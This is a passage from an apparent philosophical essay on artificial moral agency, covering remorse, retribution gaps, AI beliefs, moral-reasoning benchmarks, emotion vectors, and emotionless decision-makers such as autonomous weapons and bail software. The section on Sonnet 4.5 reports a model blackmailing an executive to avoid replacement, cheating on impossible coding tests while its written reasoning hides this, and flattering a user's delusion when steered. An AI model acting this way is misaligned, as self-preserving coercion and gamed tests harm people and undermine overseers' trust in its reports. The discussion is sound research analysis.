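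Semler agrees that companies, and artificial moral agents, can have all the functions of guilt. She imagines an oil spill caused by the way a company works, with no individual clearly responsible. The company can pay for the damage and review its safety procedures, but Semler thinks people would still want someone to feel bad about the spill, and the company can't feel bad. She concludes only that people can't hold the company responsible in every way they would like, not that it isn't responsible.

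### Whether wanting remorse is a moral reason

Shoemaker tries to explain what angry people want by asking what leads them to forgive. According to the psychological research he cites, the best predictor of forgiveness is sincere remorse. Apologies and compensation help too, but he thinks people value them mainly as signs of remorse. He describes remorse as a painful recognition of what one did from the victim's point of view, worded in one questionnaire as "I know how you feel now."

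Shoemaker grants that a company may have a functional equivalent of guilt, which moves people to make repairs. He denies that it could have an equivalent of remorse, which makes people keep going over the harm. Remorse may lead someone to apologise, but Shoemaker thinks the victim also wants the wrongdoer to see the harm as she does, whatever the wrongdoer does about it. A company can't do this, so he thinks it makes no sense to demand it in anger. Yet companies also seem blameworthy. He explains this by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility, so an agent can be responsible in one way but not in another.

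Some philosophers, including Pamela Hieronymi, Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith, avoid the paradox by treating blame as a form of protest. Suppose an enslaved man angrily condemns a slaveholder, who only laughs. The condemnation is still justified, because the man is standing up for himself. Ruth could likewise protest against what the agent did without expecting it to feel anything.

Shoemaker replies that people can protest without blaming anyone, as Sister Helen Prejean does when she holds a vigil outside a prison to draw attention to an execution. This shows that blame is more than protest, but not that what protest lacks must be a demand for remorse. A better reply is that the slaveholder could presumably feel remorse if he came to see the enslaved man as an equal, while Ruth's agent could never feel it.

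Even if angry people do want remorse, they may not be owed it. Victims sometimes want the wrongdoer's family to suffer too, and nobody owes them that. To find out whether remorse is different, we can ask why Ruth might want it.

Ruth might want reassurance. Shoemaker borrows the economist Robert Frank's idea that painful emotions like remorse are hard to fake, and so show that a person is committed to certain values. This gives Ruth a good reason to want remorse from a human neighbour. But if she could inspect how the agent makes its plans and see that it now puts promises before chess, she would be reassured even if it felt no remorse.

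Ruth might instead want acknowledgement. The agent treated her mother's letters as less important than a game, and she can reasonably demand that it recognise this was wrong. The agent can do so by judging that its action was wrong and explaining why. If Shoemaker is right, this isn't enough, because the agent also has to feel some of what she feels. Ruth would then be missing something that matters morally, but the agent could still be to blame. If a drunk driver dies in a crash he caused, the cyclist he injured will never get any remorse from him. The cyclist has reason to mind, but the driver was still to blame. The comparison isn't exact, since the driver could have felt remorse if he had lived, but it suggests that a lack of remorse doesn't excuse the wrongdoer, even though the victim loses something by it.

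Or Ruth might simply want the agent to suffer. Whether that gives her a moral reason depends on whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which philosophers dispute.

### Retribution gaps and vulnerability gaps

In 2016, John Danaher coined the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish a robot because they think the wrongdoer deserves it, but the robot isn't a suitable target. This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what happened. If Semler is right about Ruth's agent, the agent is to blame for the ruined letters, so there is no responsibility gap. There may still be a retribution gap, because nothing anyone does to the agent will make it suffer. One danger of such gaps is that people may direct their anger at someone who did nothing wrong, as in the boycott of the petrol stations. But those who think that nobody deserves to suffer won't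 regard the gap itself as a loss.

Semler adds that retribution may not require feeling, since an agent with desires can fail to get what it wants. For example, Ruth could take away the agent's chess set. This would be retribution, and not just an inconvenience, only if something can be bad for an agent that never feels bad.

It is strange to punish an agent if nothing can be bad for it. Semler assumes that artificial moral agents have no wellbeing or rights, and concludes that people could punish them in whatever way produces the best results. They could reprogram an agent repeatedly, destroy it, or punish it for something it hadn't done. But punishing someone normally expresses the judgment that they are guilty. If people could reprogram Ruth's agent just as readily when it was innocent, reprogramming it would be closer to maintenance than to punishment. Semler can still say that the agent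 is to blame, but this would make little difference to how people may treat it.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant describe a "vulnerability gap". They write mainly about large systems of people and technology in which many parties share responsibility, but Semler applies their idea to individual agents. People who answer for what they did make themselves vulnerable to the reasons of the person they harmed. If Ruth told a human neighbour that the letters were all she had left of her mother's handwriting, it might hurt him to hear this, and he couldn't simply decide not to be hurt. The agent could take in the same fact and give it the proper weight in its future decisions without being hurt by it.

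The vulnerability gap would remain even if people gave up on retribution. Ruth may not want her neighbour to suffer for what he did, but she may still want her words to affect him. Her words can also affect the agent in a functional sense, because it would change its plans in response to them. Vallor and Vierkant's idea therefore leads back to the question of whether Ruth is owed a felt response or only a response to her reasons.

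### Answering for oneself

Accountability among people is mutual. Ruth can demand an explanation from her neighbour, and he can ask her whether she is being fair. *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) argues that this practice depends on reflective self-consciousness, the capacity to make up one's own mind about what to think and do, and to answer for it. A creature can have experiences without this capacity. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food and presumably has experiences, but it can't ask itself whether its expectation is justified.

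A responsible agent must also do more than observe its own mind. Someone who says "I'm going to lose my temper" may only be predicting what she will do, as an onlooker could. If she promises to keep her temper, she commits herself, and others can hold her to it. To be accountable in this way, Ruth's agent has to treat yesterday's promise as its own, see that staying in to play chess conflicted with that promise, and be able to explain or change its priorities. Rousse thinks moral accountability requires such capacities, and also requires people to recognise one another as accountable within shared institutions.

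Rousse thinks that reflective self-consciousness in humans depends on experience. But Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have speculated that an artificial system might have the same abilities without experience. It would then be a moral agent but not a moral patient, at least if moral patients must have experiences. Rousse calls this "a moral anomaly" and says that such a system couldn't "give a damn", because it has nothing at stake to make it care about being wrong or being wronged.

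However, Rousse also uses "giving a damn", a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, for a set of abilities that includes noticing one's mistakes and being motivated to correct them. An unfeeling agent could give a damn in that sense. It couldn't if giving a damn means feeling that something is at stake, but then Rousse would have to show that accountability requires the feeling as well as the abilities. The argument does show that having feelings isn't enough for accountability, since a sensitive creature that couldn't take a position and defend it would fall short.

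### Two apologies

Suppose Ruth has another neighbour, Martin, who once did the same thing. He promised to bring in some boxes, stayed at home to play chess, and let the rain ruin a bundle of her father's letters. Martin was horrified. He could hardly look at her when he apologised, and he lay awake imagining her unfolding the wet pages. But he never offered to have the letters restored, and a month later he forgot another promise.

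In its apology, the agent tells Ruth that it stayed in to play chess, that this was wrong because she was relying on it, and that it feels nothing about what happened. It then pays a conservator to dry and flatten the pages, finds copies of some of the letters at her aunt's house, and changes how it plans its day to put promises before games.

The agent has done more for Ruth, and it has also been honest. *Corporate Sincerity* counts a company as sincere when the values it expresses actually guide what it says or does, and this account would fit the agent too. The agent's apology passes this test because its concern for promises explains both the apology and the repairs. The agent would not have been sincere if it had said it felt terrible.

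Shoemaker points out that people would take back their forgiveness if they discovered that a wrongdoer had only pretended to feel remorse. But they would object partly to the deception, and the agent hasn't deceived Ruth. She may have good reason to stop being angry with it and trust it with her boxes again. If forgiveness requires remorse, she can't fully forgive it, but she can regard the matter as settled.

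An apology also means little if the concern it expresses doesn't last beyond the conversation. The talk *AI, Consciousness, and Moral Disorientation* argues that today's AI systems can apologise and express concern, but they produce that concern afresh each time, with no continuing care behind it. Ruth would have little reason to rely on such an apology, but the same would be true if a human felt very sorry, apologised, and forgot her overnight.

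Martin still gave Ruth something the agent can't, because for a while he was also hurt by what happened to her letters. This might matter little to her if she mainly wanted the letters back. It would probably matter more if he had read them aloud at a party, since he could repair less of the harm and she would have more reason to want him to know how it felt. Even then, his remorse would do little to make up for breaking his next promise.

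## Whether current AI systems respond to moral reasons

The agent that let the rain ruin Ruth's letters is imaginary. Semler thinks no existing AI system could break a promise for a bad reason and understand why that was wrong, as that agent did. Her case against delegating moral decisions to current systems assumes that they aren't moral agents, and she gives two grounds for this in her thesis. The first is that they lack the beliefs, desires and intentions that intentional action requires, so they aren't agents at all. The second is that they show very little moral competence, so they wouldn't be moral agents even if they were agents.

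The thesis dates from January 2025. Most of Semler's evidence comes from ChatGPT, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models behind it, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. The newest system she discusses is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 as a model that reasons before it answers. Some of her evidence is therefore out of date, though that doesn't make her arguments wrong.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he may spend this month's pay on concert tickets. He has promised to repay his sister on Friday, and she needs the money for her rent. The chatbot says he should repay her first because she is relying on him. That is good advice, but it is much harder to tell whether the sister's need for rent money affected the chatbot's answer.

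### Whether current systems have beliefs and desires

Semler doesn't defend a theory of what beliefs and desires are. She takes two popular theories and argues that current systems fail on both.

Under interpretivism, which Semler takes from Daniel Dennett, an entity has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A woman's wish to make guacamole explains why she buys avocados, but an alarm clock's design is enough to explain why it rings. Semler adds that the attribution has to be useful, since anyone can say that a volcano erupts because it wants to.

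She thinks it is less useful for chatbots than it first appears, because their apparent beliefs are unstable. Rewording a question can change ChatGPT's answer completely, and users can get around its refusals with the right instructions. Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare this with a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot answers without settling on an object, so it may name a different one each time the user regenerates its final reply. Semler thinks ChatGPT's design explains such behaviour better than beliefs would. Tom McCoy and colleagues found, for example, that language models decode a simple cipher more accurately when the hidden message is a common phrase. Predicting likely text would explain this better than knowing how the cipher works.

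AlphaZero looks more like something with a desire to win. But its training is over, so if the rules of chess changed, it would keep making moves that were now illegal, however many games it lost. Semler thinks a real agent would learn. This doesn't fully support her conclusion, because some people with damage to the hippocampus can't form lasting memories of a new rule either, and they still have beliefs. They can follow the rule while someone keeps reminding them of it. A chatbot can also follow a new rule within a single conversation, so the objection works better against AlphaZero than against chatbots.

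On the other theory, representationalism, beliefs and desires are internal representations of the world. Semler doubts that a system can acquire these from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that is very good at statistics, intercepts the messages between two islanders and learns to impersonate one of them. They predict that it would fail if the other islander were in danger and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has no experience of sticks. Semler also thinks there is too little evidence that language models have inner models of the world. In one study, GPT-4 agreed with people about which strange objects count as mops, even when researchers changed the account of how someone made or used them, but the study covered only mops, pencils and whistles. Models that had learned that A is B also often failed to infer that B is A.

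Much of this evidence concerns things that models couldn't do in 2023 or 2024, such as multiplying long numbers or using outside tools, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing programs, running them, and trying something else when a test fails. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about sticks, but many have learned from images as well as text, so they don't quite refute Bender and Koller. Semler's point about instability remains more relevant to current models.

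### The case that some systems are agents

Patrick Butlin makes perhaps the best philosophical case that some existing AI systems are agents. He thinks an agent only has to learn which outputs lead to good results over time, and produce them because they do. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, can meet this standard. Some also predict the results of each option several steps ahead. Butlin thinks these systems act for reasons in a minimal sense, because the facts they predict count in favour of what they do.

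Semler replies that even if Butlin's argument is right, the AI systems it covers aren't acting for moral reasons. She considers whether the argument might also cover ChatGPT, since OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train it. She classes this training as the kind that teaches a system to look ahead. That is doubtful, because the training usually just scores the model's answers and doesn't teach it to predict what will happen next, so Butlin's argument may not apply to ChatGPT.

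The interpretivist case is stronger for newer systems. In one of the tests that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 plays Alex, an email assistant at an imaginary company. Alex learns from the emails that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In 22 percent of runs, the model blackmails Kyle. It works out how long it has left and what Kyle would hate people to know, then drafts a threat in careful office language. It is hard to explain this threat without mentioning what the model was trying to achieve. Saying that it was predicting likely text doesn't explain the threat, because that would be equally true if it had left Kyle alone.

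Semler could answer that the model is only playing a role. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves compare the model to a novelist writing a character, and a novelist who could have the character choose blackmail or reject it needn't share the character's desires. The model resorted to blackmail in some runs of the same scenario and not in others, so a wish to survive explains some runs much better than it explains the model as a whole.

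Perhaps, then, each run is a separate agent. Semler rejects this because she finds it implausible that a prompt could turn a non-agent into an agent. But she also says that particular applications of a model are better candidates for moral agency than the model itself, just as a crowd isn't an agent but a well-organised company may be. A prompt can organise a model by giving it a job, tools and a record of what it has done so far, so Semler needs to explain why this kind of organisation could never be enough for agency.

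Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, agree with Semler that current systems aren't agents, but they set a different standard. Their example of basic agency is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They think current AI systems lack even this, because the systems pursue objectives people programmed into them and can't learn from experience as they go. Full autonomy requires more, including the ability to question one's own values. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed on them, except that the systems can't revise those values.

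The bacterium didn't choose its goal either, since evolution gave it one. Nobody programmed Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail executives. The comparison with oppression supports a claim about autonomy better than one about agency, because people who grow up under oppression are still agents. Like Semler, though, Formosa and colleagues don't rule out a future moral agent that lacks consciousness.

### What a good answer shows

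Semler's second ground doesn't depend on any of this. She finds that current systems, whether or not they are agents, show only the beginnings of an ability to respond to moral reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids bumping into people, but only in the same way it avoids chairs. ChatGPT does better because it can recognize a racist or dangerous request in the middle of a conversation about something else.

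Semler doubts that ChatGPT treats the racism of a request as a moral reason to refuse it. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by asking people to rank possible answers. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the training pushes ChatGPT towards answers that the second model scores highly. Semler concludes that ChatGPT is tracking what people prefer, and that if people had ranked sexist answers highly, it would have produced them. She compares it to a man who does the right thing by not telling a sexist joke, but does so because the women in the room would stop talking to him rather than because the joke is wrong.

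This argument relies too much on how ChatGPT learned. A girl whose parents praised her for sharing might have turned out selfish if they had praised her for grabbing, but she may still share her lunch today because her brother is hungry. Semler answers that children grow up to question what their parents taught them, and she sees no sign that training a system on ranked answers could give it this ability. She may be right, but then the problem is that the system can't reflect on its values, and researchers would have to test for that directly.

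High scores on moral tests don't show that a model responds to moral reasons. Researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 the Defining Issues Test, which presents a dilemma and asks people to rate and rank the considerations that bear on it. GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students, and three other models did about as well as average adults. As Semler points out, the theory behind the test is famous, so the models had probably learned from examples of the answers it rewards. They also only had to pick out good reasons, which doesn't show that those reasons affected their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for moral talk that sounds mature but may have no causal connection to the verdict. It also reports that structured prompts may raise a model's accuracy on a benchmark without changing the stage of moral development that its explanations display.

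Low scores can also mislead if they come from older models. Semler cites earlier models' poor results on test cases about justice, duties and virtues. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises wider research in which models match people's preferences in fairly clear cases, but are uncertain or show exaggerated biases in complicated ones.

### Changing one detail

A more revealing test is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the chatbot's verdict stays the same. If the concert is on a rainy evening instead of a sunny one, the chatbot should still tell the man to repay his sister.

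*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method. The researchers instruct a model to rewrite a dilemma with exactly one morally irrelevant detail changed, such as the weather, the time of day or somebody's hobby. In other versions, they remove a sentence of background. They forbid any change to people's relationships or intentions, or to the outcome, so a system that responds to moral reasons should not change its verdict.

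*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests whether irrelevant material changes models' moral judgments. The researchers collected 60 emotionally charged pictures and stories that had nothing to do with the moral question and inserted them into existing tests. These distractors could shift the models' judgments by over 30 percent, even when the right answer was unambiguous.

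This is good evidence that something other than moral reasons affects the verdicts. But the same paper notes that smells and background noise affect human judgments too, and humans are moral agents. Semler would reply that people's judgment is generally sensible despite such lapses. To support her, researchers would have to show that models are much more easily distracted than people, and a large shift measured only in models doesn't show that.

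A relevant detail is also easy to mistake for an irrelevant one. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* studies changes known to alter human verdicts, and lists several from earlier research, such as changing how closely the people involved are related. Many philosophers think it matters morally whether the person in danger is your daughter, so a model that changes its verdict for this reason may be responding to the case correctly.

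Verdicts can also be suspiciously stable. In the Ash Center's *Crocodile tears, Can the ethical-moral intelligence of AI models be trusted?*, the researcher Sarah Hubbard describes giving AI models dilemmas in which two important values conflicted. The models described the decisions as difficult, but chose the same option in 87 percent of the dilemmas. Hubbard suspects that they have a hidden ranking of values and that the struggle is only for show. The figure alone doesn't establish this, since a doctor can agonise over every request to break a patient's confidence and refuse every time. A stable ranking would also count against Semler's claim that nothing in these systems is stable enough to be a belief or desire.

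### Whether the stated reason caused the answer

The chatbot explained its advice by saying that the sister was relying on the money. *RFEval* (2026), which isn't specifically about morality, sets out two conditions for accepting such an explanation. The reasoning has to be consistent with the answer, and changing the reasoning has to change what comes after it. If researchers replaced the chatbot's reasoning with an argument for buying the tickets, and it still advised repaying the sister without explaining why, its original reasoning probably didn't affect its advice.

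*MoReBench* (2025) reports an experiment on whether replacing a model's reasoning changes its choice in moral dilemmas. For 30 cases, human experts wrote reasoning in favour of each of the two possible actions. The researchers recorded what models chose after their own reasoning, after expert reasoning for the same action, and after expert reasoning for the other action. They found the substituted reasoning could materially affect the final choice, and concluded that the models' reasoning is "moderately faithful".

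So the written reasoning does affect the verdict, at least in these models, which is the best evidence so far against Semler's suspicion that it plays no part. But a model could also pass this test by accepting any argument it is given. Semler cites a study in which language models gave up correct answers when users raised invalid objections. A system that responds to moral reasons should follow the experts' argument for buying the tickets if it is good and resist it if it is bad. To test this, researchers would need to insert bad arguments as well as good ones.

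A model's written reasoning can also affect its answer while leaving out another influence on it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a programming task that it couldn't complete honestly, because one test required an impossible speed. It cheated 30 percent of the time by writing code that passed the tests but would fail on other inputs. When the researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with desperation, it cheated every time, yet its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical and didn't reveal the change.

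The experiment shows that a well-written justification reveals little about why a system did what it did. People might be no better at explaining their own behavior. If someone secretly put a stimulant in a man's coffee and he then quarrelled with his sister, he would probably blame something she said.

### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of internal activity for 171 emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5, although some philosophers would expect a system without feelings to have nothing resembling desperation. The researchers had the model write stories about characters with each emotion, recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories, and isolated the pattern distinctive to each emotion. They call these patterns emotion vectors, and could "steer" the model by strengthening or weakening a vector while it worked.

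The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In otherwise identical user messages about taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker as the dose rose to a dangerous level. This is some evidence of sensitivity to a morally relevant fact, and Semler counts such sensitivity as part of responding to moral reasons.

They also affect what the model does. In the scenario with Kyle, slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 percent, while strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Perhaps nervousness helps restrain the model, much as a twinge of dread warns people off a losing pack of cards. But more warmth wasn't always better. The model normally disagreed politely with a user who claimed that his paintings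 predicted disasters, but with "loving" strengthened it encouraged him to think he had a gift. The tests with Kyle used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

These results count both for and against responsiveness to moral reasons. Kyle's interests were the same in every run, and so was the moral case against blackmailing him, but a small internal change more than tripled the rate of blackmail. However, emotions also affect how well people respond to reasons, and we don't conclude that someone who commits a crime out of desperation was never a moral agent.

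It is less clear that the vectors function as emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions", but they mean human-like patterns of behaviour that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The "guilty" vector activates when a user writes that he forgot his mother's birthday, but that guilt is the user's, and functional guilt would have to be about the system's own wrongdoing. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, fictional characters and the assistant, and they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words.

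*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar objection. A model that learns from human writing will learn how people relate fear to anger and shame, and will use those concepts to predict text, so changing the concepts should change the text. To show that a model has emotions of its own, researchers would need to find states that change with its own history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain. The "desperate" vector rising as Sonnet 4.5 fails one test after another is a step toward this, but a novelist writing about a programmer in that situation would also imagine the character growing more desperate with each failure.

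In animals, emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds that the vectors change the model's output without this kind of reorganisation. Sofroniew and colleagues do report that vectors such as "unsettled" become active when the model repeatedly checks its answer, which looks a little like worry. But they only observed the two together, so the checking may not depend on the vector. They also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity, though they point out that the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it might not need one.

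The findings about Sonnet 4.5 don't show whether language models have subjective experiences, as Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, acknowledges. Anthropic still recommends reasoning about models in psychological terms where this helps predict their behaviour. It suggests watching for surges of desperation as an early warning of misconduct, and warns that training a model not to express emotions might only teach it to hide them.

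A zombie would also have internal states that steer its behaviour, so steering experiments can't show whether an emotion is felt. Asking the model wouldn't help much, since it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. If Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require feeling, this uncertainty doesn't affect her view of current systems. Véliz thinks moral agency does require feeling, so she would have to know whether Sonnet 4.5 feels anything before she could say for certain that it lacks moral agency for that reason.

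## The case for decision-makers without emotions

Some people think a lack of feeling is an advantage in a decision-maker. Fear can make a soldier shoot too soon, and a bad mood can make a judge too harsh, even when they know what they ought to do. A machine that felt neither might make better decisions. This argument is about the results of decisions, so it doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent.

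### Weapons without fear or anger

A car approaches a military checkpoint at dusk and doesn't slow down. The driver may be a bomber, or may just not have seen the sign. A soldier who waits to find out could die, so he may well shoot first. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot could take the risk of waiting.

Arkin expects robots to behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he gives six reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without the anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgment. It can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner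 in 1988. His other reasons are that robots could have better sensors, combine information faster, and report misconduct by the soldiers beside them. These three have little to do with emotion, since they would also apply to a robot that had emotions.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. People who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations. The survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment, since heavy fighting might produce both, but anger probably played some part.

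Some of Arkin's other evidence points the opposite way, suggesting that some soldiers do wrong because they feel too little for the people they kill. He worries about operators in Nevada who bomb targets in Afghanistan, because distance lets people pretend that they aren't killing anyone and so feel no regret. He also says that dehumanising the enemy suppresses soldiers' guilt. A robot without emotions would avoid the wrongs that some soldiers commit out of anger or fear, but it would need something other than regret to restrain it.

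In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin describes an "ethical adaptor" for armed robots, a simple attempt at functional guilt that uses a mathematical model of the emotion. If an attack does much more damage than expected, the adaptor changes the robot's behaviour to make a repeat less likely. Arkin reports results only from simulations. His ideal weapon would lack rage and fear but have functional guilt. He also hopes to give compassion and remorse to robots that care for children and older people.

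Arkin's practical proposals are cautious. "I don't know how to program a robot to be good," he says in the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, but he thinks he can give one constraints that make it refuse some orders. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supports a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they meet international standards, and wants armies to use them only in narrow situations, alongside human soldiers. If they turned out to spare more civilians than soldiers do, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use them. Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for letting them choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but he still thinks there is something ethically wrong with doing so.

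Arkin says that these weapons have no moral agency, so a human must always bear responsibility for using them. He can therefore argue for them without settling what moral agency requires. Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), recommend that philosophers also set that question aside. They find the debate about whether machines could be moral agents confused and of little practical use, and would rather ask how, and how far, artificial entities should be involved in human practices that normally assume the participants are responsible. At the checkpoint, this means asking who may switch the weapon on, who investigates if it kills the father, and who has to face his family.

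These questions may have different answers for a weapon and a court, but it is hard to answer them all without returning to the older question. Arkin insists on a responsible human partly because he thinks the weapon can't be responsible. If it could be, the human might still share the blame, but the father's family could hold the weapon to account as well.

### Empathy for one child

Anger is an easy emotion to do without, but in *Against Empathy* the psychologist Paul Bloom (2014) criticises one that most people admire. He argues against affective empathy, which he calls "emotional" empathy, rather than cognitive empathy.

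Bloom thinks empathy is biased towards people who are familiar or nearby, and responds poorly to the number of people affected. In Guernica's interview *The Trouble with Empathy*, he says that it makes people care more about one little girl stuck in a well than about climate change. It can even help start a war, if one victim's story makes people so angry that they ignore how many others the war will kill. In a talk, Bloom (2016) points out that empathy also gives no guidance about wrongs that have no identifiable victim. Cheating on taxes is wrong, for example, but there is nobody in particular whose pain one could feel.

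In the talk, he discusses an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a fictional girl who was seriously ill and on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children who had a stronger claim. They were more likely to do so if the researchers had asked them to imagine how Sheri felt. The researchers had not asked them to imagine how the other children felt, though those children presumably felt just as bad.

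Hospital software that allocates the last intensive-care bed would have no such favourite among the patients, unless its designers or its data gave it one. But according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, Bloom wants people to feel compassion, which he describes as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". Eric Schwitzgebel's post *Empathy Anger and Richness of Life* (2017) compares Bloom with the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who would like people to get rid of anger. Schwitzgebel notes that both argue mainly on practical grounds and want to replace a harmful emotional response with a better one. So Bloom's argument favours a decision-maker whose feelings differ from most people's, but it doesn't show that one with no feelings would be better still.

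The bias may also be easier to change than Bloom suggests. Gregory Peterson, in *Empathy as Virtue versus Empathy as Fixed Trait*, replies that people's empathy changes with their surroundings and with learning. A doctor could make a habit of picturing the other children on the list before moving Sheri up. That would take effort, and she would have to remember to do it on busy days, whereas the software would treat the other children the same way every time.

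### Football results and juvenile sentences

The participants who favoured Sheri were at least responding to something about her. Emotions unrelated to a decision can also affect it, and the person deciding may not notice.

Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, looked for this effect in the juvenile courts of Louisiana, where Louisiana State University's football team has a huge following. They studied the sentences that 209 judges gave to 9,234 first-time offenders between 1996 and 2012, in the working weeks after Saturdays in the football season. They used betting odds to identify the results that would have shocked fans. The team lost 14 of the 122 games that bookmakers expected it to win by at least four points. Because the odds reflect how good the two teams were, which of these games it lost was largely a matter of chance.

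In the week after an upset loss, sentences were about 32 days longer than after an expected win, an increase of about 6 percent on the average sentence of 514 days. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 days. Unexpected wins had no clear effect, and neither did losses in games that were expected to be close. Upset losses also didn't change whether judges put offenders in custody or on probation, and their effect on sentence length was gone by the second week.

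The increase was largest among the judges most likely to care, those who had been undergraduates at the university. They added about 72 days, while the other judges added 11, too few to distinguish from zero. Eren and Mocan can't rule out that upset lawyers or defendants behaved differently in court, but the difference between the two groups suggests that the judges themselves were responsible for much of the increase.

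The extra days fell mostly on Black defendants, whose sentences rose by about 43 days, compared with about 5 for white defendants. The evidence for a difference between the groups is fairly weak, though. When Eren and Mocan left football out of the analysis, they found no racial gap in sentences for similar offences. Perhaps the judges had a bias that affected their sentencing only when they were in a bad mood.

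Fourteen games is a small sample, and some similar findings have been disputed. A famous study reported that Israeli judges were more likely to grant parole after a food break, but as Eren and Mocan mention, critics questioned whether the order of the cases was random. Still, the Louisiana study passed several checks, including one showing that unexpected results by other prominent college teams made no difference to the sentences.

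A program that worked out sentences from the offence and the offender's record would give the same sentence whoever had won on Saturday. The court would gain from this and lose nothing. But that is no reason to also get rid of a judge's pity for a boy who stole food because his parents had left him alone for a week. Her pity is a response to a fact about the case, and it may lead her to ask questions she would otherwise have missed.

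### Predicting who will come back to court

The best-known evidence that software could improve on judges comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a program to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if released. They chose this risk because New York law told judges to consider no other. They then simulated what would have happened if judges had released defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest.

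The simulated policy cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The researchers calculated that it could have made such gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 percent.

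These results are old, and no judge used the program in the study. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had received similar cases. The program also predicted only whether a defendant would come back to court. It could not decide whether jailing a woman was worth it if her children would go into care, which is a moral question even when the law tells the judge to ignore it.

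A later experiment in a working court was less encouraging. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025) report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. The researchers also estimated that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse, even though neither would be swayed by a football result. Results from one county may not apply to all courts, and the score was much simpler than Kleinberg's program.

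### Emotion as a warning

Emotions can also tell people that something is going wrong. Bloom (2017) concedes this in *Is empathy overrated?* with the example of a teenager being bullied. A bystander might be tempted to join in, but then he feels the victim's pain and doesn't, and he may even stand up for him.

The same thing can happen to an official who applies a rule. A benefits officer has to tell a mother that she must repay a year's support because she left out one form. She starts to cry, and he feels terrible. He can't yet say what is wrong with the decision, since it follows a clear rule. But the feeling gives him a reason to stop and ask whether anyone meant the rule to do this to her.

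The feeling doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. People also cry when officials turn down fraudulent claims, and a Louisiana judge who felt unusually stern on a Monday might have taken his mood as a sign that the boy in front of him deserved harsh treatment. A feeling is useful as a warning only if the person then looks for what caused it. If the man at the benefits office finds that the mother really did pay for the childcare, he has a reason to help her that doesn't depend on how he feels.

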